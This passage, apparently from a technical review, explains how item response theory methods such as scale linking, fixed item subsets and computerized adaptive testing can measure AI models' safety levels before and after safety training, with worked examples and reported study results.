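When discriminations are equal, linking two scales through shared items only requires adding a constant. Suppose three shared items have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 on the old scale and −1.6, −0.8 and −0.3 on the new one. The differences are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, so the developer adds their average, 1.1, to every difficulty and safety level on the new scale. The standard error of this constant is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of shared items. With ten shared items and a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the standard error is 0.13 logits. This error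 affects every comparison between the two suites, and drawing more responses from the trained model doesn't reduce it.

Linking requires that the shared items have not leaked into training data. If they are 1 logit easier for newer models only because those models were trained on them, the linking procedure moves the whole new scale up by 1 logit. Newer models then appear 1 logit safer than they are, even on new items that have never leaked. Keeping the shared items private reduces this risk, and a developer can check for leaks by looking for shared items whose difficulty has changed much more than the others'.

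Wang and colleagues added harder items to a calibrated suite, using the models already tested on it to place the new items on the same scale. They combined harmful requests with techniques such as role-play to find items that a new model responded to safely about half the time. They then gave these items to the original nine models and estimated the items' difficulties while holding those models' safety levels fixed. Finally, they estimated the new model's safety level from the old and new items together.

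The safety levels of the nine models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B, a model from outside the panel, was estimated at 3.60 on the old items and 3.28 after the researchers added 47 harder ones. The reported standard error of the second estimate was 0.03, but that figure was calculated as if the item difficulties were known, and the nine models provide little evidence about items this hard. Even the safest of them would respond safely to an item of difficulty 3.28 only about 10% of the time, and the least safe about 2%.

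At such low rates, small scoring errors have large effects. If the judge mislabels 2% of harmful responses as safe, a model that responds safely 2% of the time appears to do so 4% of the time, and the item looks 0.7 logits easier than it is. The same error would affect most of the new items and would not average out.

The results for another model, phi-4, suggest that the reported standard errors are too small. Its estimated level was 2.26 with 48 new items and all the old ones, but 2.80 with the same new items and only the old ones that an adaptive test had selected. The reported standard errors, 0.03 and 0.05, cannot account for a gap of 0.54. One possible cause is that Wang and colleagues assumed equal discrimination for all items, which is unrealistic for safety benchmarks. They chose this simpler curve because, when it holds, item difficulties are comparable between different groups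 of models.

Role-play and similar techniques also change the style of the items, so a developer could mistake an effect of style for an effect of difficulty. A better design would separate the two effects by including plainly worded hard items and easy items that use role-play.

### Fixed subsets of safety benchmarks

Once a large benchmark has calibrated items, a developer can select a small subset and use it for every model. Spagliardi and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with random selection:

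- Total information ranks each item by the information it provides, summed over all the models in the calibration pool, and takes the highest-ranked items.
- Marginal information adds one item at a time, always choosing the item that most reduces the models' combined standard errors, given the items already in the subset.
- The balanced method does the same but takes items in turn from each quarter of the benchmark's difficulty range, with an equal number of items in each quarter.

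The researchers held out ten models when calibrating the items and choosing the subsets, then compared each subset's ranking of those ten with the full benchmark's. The table gives the average rank correlations over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models.

| Benchmark | Items in the subset | Total information | Marginal information | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
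| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 68 of 11,435 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Selection by total information did worse than random selection on Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SafetyBench. The method ignores the items already chosen, so it can fill a subset with items that all measure the same part of the scale. Selection by marginal information partly avoids this, because another similar item adds little information about a model that the subset already measures well.

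Balancing the subset over difficulty helped greatly on SafetyBench, hurt on AIR-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, and made little difference elsewhere. It also can't add levels of difficulty that a benchmark lacks. If nearly all of a benchmark's items are easy for current models, most of the four quarters consist of easy items, and the balanced subset is mostly easy too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the traits they had found across eight benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside a quarter of the models and used the tests to predict those models' full scores.

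| Test | Typical error, selected items | Typical error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 points | 6.2 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The selected items did better each time, but only barely for contextual harm. When the researchers predicted a combined score for all eight benchmarks, a fixed test beat random items at sizes from 10 to 50, but random items did better in larger tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026), which used 65 models and 163 capability tasks, also found that the advantage faded. By about 64 items, the simpler selection methods predicted results on new tasks no better than random selection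 did.

Question selection is most likely to fail when the new model is better than every model used for calibration, which is what a developer hopes for after safety training. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this on seven capability datasets by using weaker models to choose the questions and then testing the strongest 30% of models. A random sample beat all but one of the selection methods, and its confidence interval overlapped with that method's. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise caution that their short tests may not stay informative for future models.

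### Rankings are not effects

These studies measured how well a subset reproduces a ranking or a full score, but not the error in an intervention's estimated effect. A subset can reproduce a ranking well and still estimate an effect poorly. Suppose the safety levels in a pool have a standard deviation of 1, and a subset measures each level with an independent error of 0.48. The measured levels will correlate with the true levels at 0.90. But the error in the difference between two models is 0.68, so the developer could reliably detect only a rise of about 1.9, nearly twice the standard deviation of the pool.

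The 25-item test of refusal strictness has the same limitation. If its 4.7-point errors were independent before and after training, a measured change would have an error of nearly 7 points, which is more than the 6-point drop in the earlier 400-item example. The errors are probably correlated for two versions of one model, which would make the estimate of the change more precise, but by an unknown amount.

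Random selection also has an advantage when subsets are judged by how well they reproduce the full benchmark, because a random subset has roughly the same mix of items, including the many easy ones that provide little information about a safe model. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a study of capability benchmarks with items calibrated on only 12 models, selection by information did not reliably beat random selection at any subset size. The paper attributes this to using the ranking from the full set of items as the standard of comparison. Allowing for uncertainty in the item parameters did improve selection by information in most configurations with at least 100 items, so a developer with a small calibration pool should also allow for it.

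A suite for measuring an intervention needs a different goal. Krumdick and colleagues chose items to minimise the error in the predictions they cared about, and a developer can choose them to minimise the error in the estimated change in safety level. For example, the developer could list several plausible levels for the trained model, calculate the standard error of the rise to each, and add whichever item most reduces the average standard error. This would favour a narrow range of difficulty when the expected effect is small and well known, and a wider range when it is large or uncertain.

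To test such a suite, researchers would need many pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after safety training, and several responses from each model to every item. They could use some pairs to choose the items, then use the remaining pairs to compare the suite's estimates of the training effect with those from the full benchmark. The comparison should include interventions that move models beyond the calibrated range, where the choice of items matters most.

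## Adaptive suites that choose items for each model

A fixed suite needs a wide range of difficulty because the developer doesn't know in advance how safe the trained model will be. An adaptive suite starts from a guess about how safe the model is and uses each response to choose the next item, so a model that keeps responding safely soon gets harder items. In education, this is called computerized adaptive testing.

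### The loop

Take a pool with ten items at every difficulty from −1 to 5, in steps of 0.2, where every item has a discrimination of 1. The developer's prior for the model's safety level is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The test then repeats these steps:

1. Take the current estimate of θ, which is 0 at the start.
2. Calculate a²P(1 − P), the information that each unused item would provide at that level, and give the model the item with the most. If all discriminations are equal, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
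3. Score the response as safe or harmful.
4. Find the θ that best fits the prior and all the responses so far.
5. Stop if the standard error has reached a target or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

After a safe response to an item of difficulty 0, the new estimate is the θ that solves 1/(1 + exp(θ)) = θ/4. The left side is the gap between the observed and predicted responses. The right side is the pull of the prior, θ divided by the prior's variance. The solution is 1.04, so the second item has a difficulty of 1.0.

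| Item | Difficulty | Response | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | safe | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | safe | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | safe | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | harmful | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The fifth item would have a difficulty of 2.0. After that, the estimate moves up and down in smaller and smaller steps. Each item adds at most 0.25 to the information, so reaching a standard error of 0.4 takes at least 24 items, and reaching 0.3 takes at least 44.

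Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) proved in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* that choosing the most informative item is the best possible strategy in the long run. When the number of items is set in advance, the chance of missing the true level by more than a given margin falls as fast as any method allows as that number grows. The proof assumes that the response curve is known and that the pool has an item at every difficulty within its range. Real pools have gaps, and developers have to estimate the curve.

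An adaptive suite that draws 100 items per model from this pool would measure a rise in safety level with a standard error of about 0.29 logits, whether the rise is 0.5 or 4. For a rise of 4, the standard error was 0.78 with the narrow suite at difficulty 0 and 0.39 with the best fixed suite. An adaptive suite could match the best fixed suite with about 54 items per model, so it needs roughly half as many items as a well-designed fixed suite and a much smaller fraction of the items in a badly placed one.

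The stopping rule should suit the purpose of the test. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, that took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Balkır and colleagues stopped testing two models once they were 95% confident which one ranked higher. This rule used 32% fewer items than an adaptive test of fixed length.

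That second rule is unsuitable for measuring the size of an effect. If the rise is 4 logits, the test could easily stop at the minimum of ten items per model, when the standard error of the rise is still about 0.9. Stopping as soon as a difference is significant also tends to exaggerate the difference, because the test is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the two estimates apart. A developer who wants to know the size should set a target for the standard error of the rise itself.

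### Results for language models

Hofmann and colleagues applied this loop to language models and called it Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six capability benchmarks on 102 models, then tested checkpoints saved at many points during the initial training of six other models. For comparison, they also tested the checkpoints on randomly chosen items, scoring them either by the share of correct answers or with the fitted curve.

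| Measure | Items | Random, share correct | Random, fitted curve | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank on a related benchmark | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The fluctuation measure adds up the changes in score between consecutive checkpoints and compares the total with the overall change, so lower values mean less noise. It is the more relevant measure for a developer comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. With 500 items, choosing items adaptively halved the fluctuation but hardly improved the predicted ranks.

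Adaptive choice also avoided faulty items. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the selection rule rarely picks them. The same should be true of safety items that a judge scores erratically, but not of items that it consistently scores wrongly.

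On safety benchmarks, the gains were less consistent. In the ranking tests by Spagliardi and colleagues, adaptive choice reached a rank correlation of 0.90 on five of six benchmarks, using from 6 items (AIR-Bench 2024) to 78 (the biology part of WMDP). With the same number of items, the best of their information-based fixed subsets had a correlation at most 0.03 lower. Most of the saving therefore came from using informative items, and little from choosing different items for each model.

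Random items did slightly better than adaptive ones on HarmBench, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.90. On SafetyBench, after more than 3,000 items, adaptive selection had reached a correlation of 0.82, while random selection had reached 0.97.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared how well adaptive and random items predicted a model's full score. With ten items, the prediction error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower for adaptive choice than for random choice. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower, and with 50, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score over all eight, where it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones.

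### Why the advantage fades

Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the fading on AIR-Bench to a shortage of highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses these up first, while a random sample includes more of them by chance as it grows. For example, a pool of 400 items might contain 20 that each provide 1 unit of information about a certain model and 380 that each provide 0.05.

| Items given | Standard error, adaptive | Standard error, random |
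|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

After the first 20 items, the adaptive test has only weak items left and hardly improves. If this explanation is right, adaptive choice should help most where discriminations vary widely. The researchers found that pattern on several benchmarks, but adaptive choice also had a clear advantage on SimpleSafetyTests, which had the most uniform discriminations of the six.

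A shortage of good items explains why random choice catches up with adaptive choice, but not why it sometimes does better. One cause is that using the full benchmark as the standard of comparison favors random samples, as it does with fixed subsets. Poor calibration is another likely cause. For SafetyBench, the researchers had results from only 29 models and held out ten, which left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. Many of the items that looked most informative were probably ordinary items whose estimates were too high by chance.

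The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about HarmBench. A more precise test always reduces the error in a predicted score, but it changes a ranking only when models are close enough to swap places. The studies also used different numbers of models (77 and up to 192) and HarmBench items (400 and 296). No experiment has separated these possible causes. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that low variation between models made HarmBench easy to shorten, but this is unconvincing because similar models are normally harder to rank.

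### Repeated tests of one agent

The study closest to a series of before-and-after comparisons is from outside safety research. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, analysed 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent whose models, prompts and tools kept changing over 52 days. A full run had 519 questions and took about three hours. They used the first 287 runs for calibration and tried to predict the full pass rates of the other 287 from a subset of the questions. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

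| Questions | Random | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Here the advantage of adaptive choice grew with the number of questions, probably in part because the method predicts the results of the questions it leaves out. With 300 questions, it can run nearly all those with uncertain outcomes and predict only those with nearly certain ones. With 50, it has to predict most of the benchmark from questions of similar difficulty, using a curve that gives every question the same discrimination and places every run on a single scale.

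A version with several traits had a lower error than random choice at every size. Its error was 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200. If the errors in two runs were independent, a change measured with 200 questions would be off by about 1.5 points on average. That would be precise enough to detect the 6-point drop in the earlier 400-item example, but not a drop of 1 or 2 points.

She and Lin nevertheless chose fixed subsets for everyday use. An adaptive test needs each response before it can choose the next question, while a fixed subset can run in parallel. Fixed subsets also give every version of the agent the same questions, so developers can see which answers changed. A compromise is to choose items in batches of ten or so, which loses little precision once the estimate has settled.

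Calibration also takes work up front. With the method of Balkır and colleagues, the savings make up for that work after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A developer who needs only one comparison and has no calibrated pool of items should therefore run the whole suite on both models.

### What adaptive choice does to a before-and-after estimate

Adaptive choice makes the raw harmful-output rates useless for measuring the effect. With equal discriminations, the test seeks out items to which each model responds safely about half the time. If training raises θ from 0 to 4, both models will give harmful responses to roughly 50% of their own items, and a developer who compared those rates would conclude that training did nothing. The developer should compare the estimates of θ or reconstruct the rate on the whole pool:

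estimated rate = (harmful responses observed + sum of predicted chances of a harmful response on unused items) / number of items in the pool.

In the example pool, this would give about 78% before training and 22% after it.

The two models may also have few items in common, which rules out most item-by-item comparison. On a fixed suite, peculiarities shared by both versions of a model, such as unusual weakness on certain items due to earlier training, partly cancel. If the two versions see different items, these peculiarities add to the error. With 25 items per model and peculiarities with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of the rise would grow from 0.57 to about 0.63, and drawing more responses to the same items would not remove the added error.

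Giving both models a shared core of items restores the direct comparison. If the core is 30 of the 100 items, evenly spaced in difficulty, and the test chooses the other 70 adaptively, the standard error of the rise increases only from 0.29 to 0.31. Collecting several responses to each core item would also show whether the effect differs between items.

#### Errors in the item parameters

Adaptive tests usually treat the difficulty and discrimination of every item as known. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) explains that this makes the reported standard errors too small. Large calibration errors also make the estimates themselves less accurate, especially for test-takers at the extremes. The selection rule tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration. If an item's estimated discrimination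 is 2 and the true value is 1.4, the item's calculated information is about twice what it actually provides. A developer who stops at a target standard error will then stop much too early.

Errors in estimated item difficulty can bias results more in an adaptive suite than in a fixed one. When all items above b = 2 were 0.5 logits harder than calibrated, the evenly spaced suite underestimated a 4-logit rise by about 0.3 logits. In an adaptive test, nearly all the trained model's items come from the affected group, so the estimate would be 0.5 logits too low.

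Fink and colleagues compared three statistical methods that account for uncertainty in item parameters. A developer with the original calibration data can also resample the calibration models, refit the items each time and recompute the rise. The spread of results shows how much the estimate depends on the calibration. Priors that shrink extreme discrimination estimates also help.

Even a perfect calibration may no longer apply after training. An intervention that mainly teaches a model to resist role-play makes role-play requests easier for that model than their calibrated difficulty implies. If the hardest items in the pool are mostly role-play, the adaptive test will give the trained model almost only role-play requests. If those items have become 2 logits easier relative to the rest, the test will overestimate the model's safety on other kinds of request by about 2 logits.

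Health researchers face a similar problem when they turn a paper questionnaire into an adaptive computer test, because some questions may work differently on a screen. Riley and Carle (2012), in *Comparison of two Bayesian methods to detect mode effects*, proposed two checks. One identifies questions whose difficulty has shifted unusually far, and the other calculates a 95% interval for each question's shift between paper and computer. A developer could apply the same idea to the shared core, but one trained model provides much less evidence than hundreds of patients. Even with 64 responses per item before and after training, only shifts of a logit or more would be detectable.

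#### Too few domains

The basic selection rule uses only difficulty and discrimination, so it can fill a test with items from one domain. The simplest remedy is a quota for each domain. If the best items in one domain each provide an information of 1 and the best items in four other domains each provide 0.5, then taking four items from each domain, instead of all 20 from the first, raises the standard error of a model's level from 0.22 to 0.29. This increase is small compared with the difference between a single-domain result and the average effect over domains, which can be a logit or more.

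Quotas are not enough if the domains measure opposing tendencies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores refusal strictness in the opposite direction. The ranking they estimated from 25 adaptive items had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking on the combined score. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three benchmarks scored strictness in the same direction, raised the correlation to 0.96. In the combined score for all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard helped more than replacing random items with adaptive ones. But a strictness score counts unnecessary refusals as progress, so the developer should run a separate adaptive test for each trait.

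A statistical model with several traits can also choose items that reduce uncertainty across all of them. Krumdick and colleagues used one to predict results on 112 capability tasks that the tested models had not attempted, with an average error below 7% after 16 items. By also accounting for how much text each item required, they reached that accuracy with 22,000 tokens (units of text) instead of 141,000. In a safety suite, such a rule would tend to replace long agentic scenarios with short chat requests, so developers who use it need firm quotas for domains whose items require a lot of text.

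#### Running out of hard items

If every item in a pool has a difficulty of 0, choosing items adaptively does no better than the narrow fixed suite. A pool that extends to a difficulty of 2 is better, but 100 items at that difficulty would still give a standard error of 0.31 for a model at θ = 4, compared with 0.20 for 100 items at a difficulty of 4.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that an adaptive test of a very good model quickly reaches the items that every calibration model failed, and the calibration results can't be used to rank those items by difficulty. They recommend regularly updating the calibration with results from newer models, but developers also have to write harder items if current models already pass the hardest ones.

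Developers can easily tell when an adaptive test runs out of hard items. If the pool has enough hard items, a model should respond safely to about half of the last 20 or so items. If it responds safely to 19 of them and the test keeps choosing the hardest items available, the developer should report a lower bound on the improvement instead of a point estimate.

### Detecting a shift caused by a prompt

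No study described here has used an adaptive suite to measure real safety training. The nearest case is an experiment in which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to ask models to be as cautious as possible. When the prompt applied to every item, it raised the estimated safety level by a median of 1.69 logits. The researchers used three versions of the prompt and a subset of 196 HarmBench items.

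They then checked whether a 40-item test could detect the change by comparing the new estimate with the model's earlier one. The test flagged a run if the estimate shifted by more than the smallest difference that 40 items could detect at that safety level. It flagged 26 of the 31 runs (84%). With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 93%.

This is roughly what the theory predicts for a large shift. With 40 perfectly placed items of discrimination 1 for each model, a rise of 1.69 logits would be significant about 97% of the time. Real items are less well placed, and some shifts were smaller than the median. Even under ideal conditions, the 95% interval for the rise would run from 0.8 to 2.6 logits. A test of this length can detect that a model has become more cautious, but it can't reliably distinguish a moderate effect from one three times as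 large.

Training may also change behaviour less evenly than an instruction to be cautious about everything. When the researchers limited the caution to a model's weakest category of harm, or to prompts with a trigger phrase, the estimated safety level rose by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. To detect a rise of 0.3 logits with 80% power, a developer would need about 700 perfectly placed items of discrimination 1 for each model. If the effect were confined to one category, a separate test of that category would need far fewer items.
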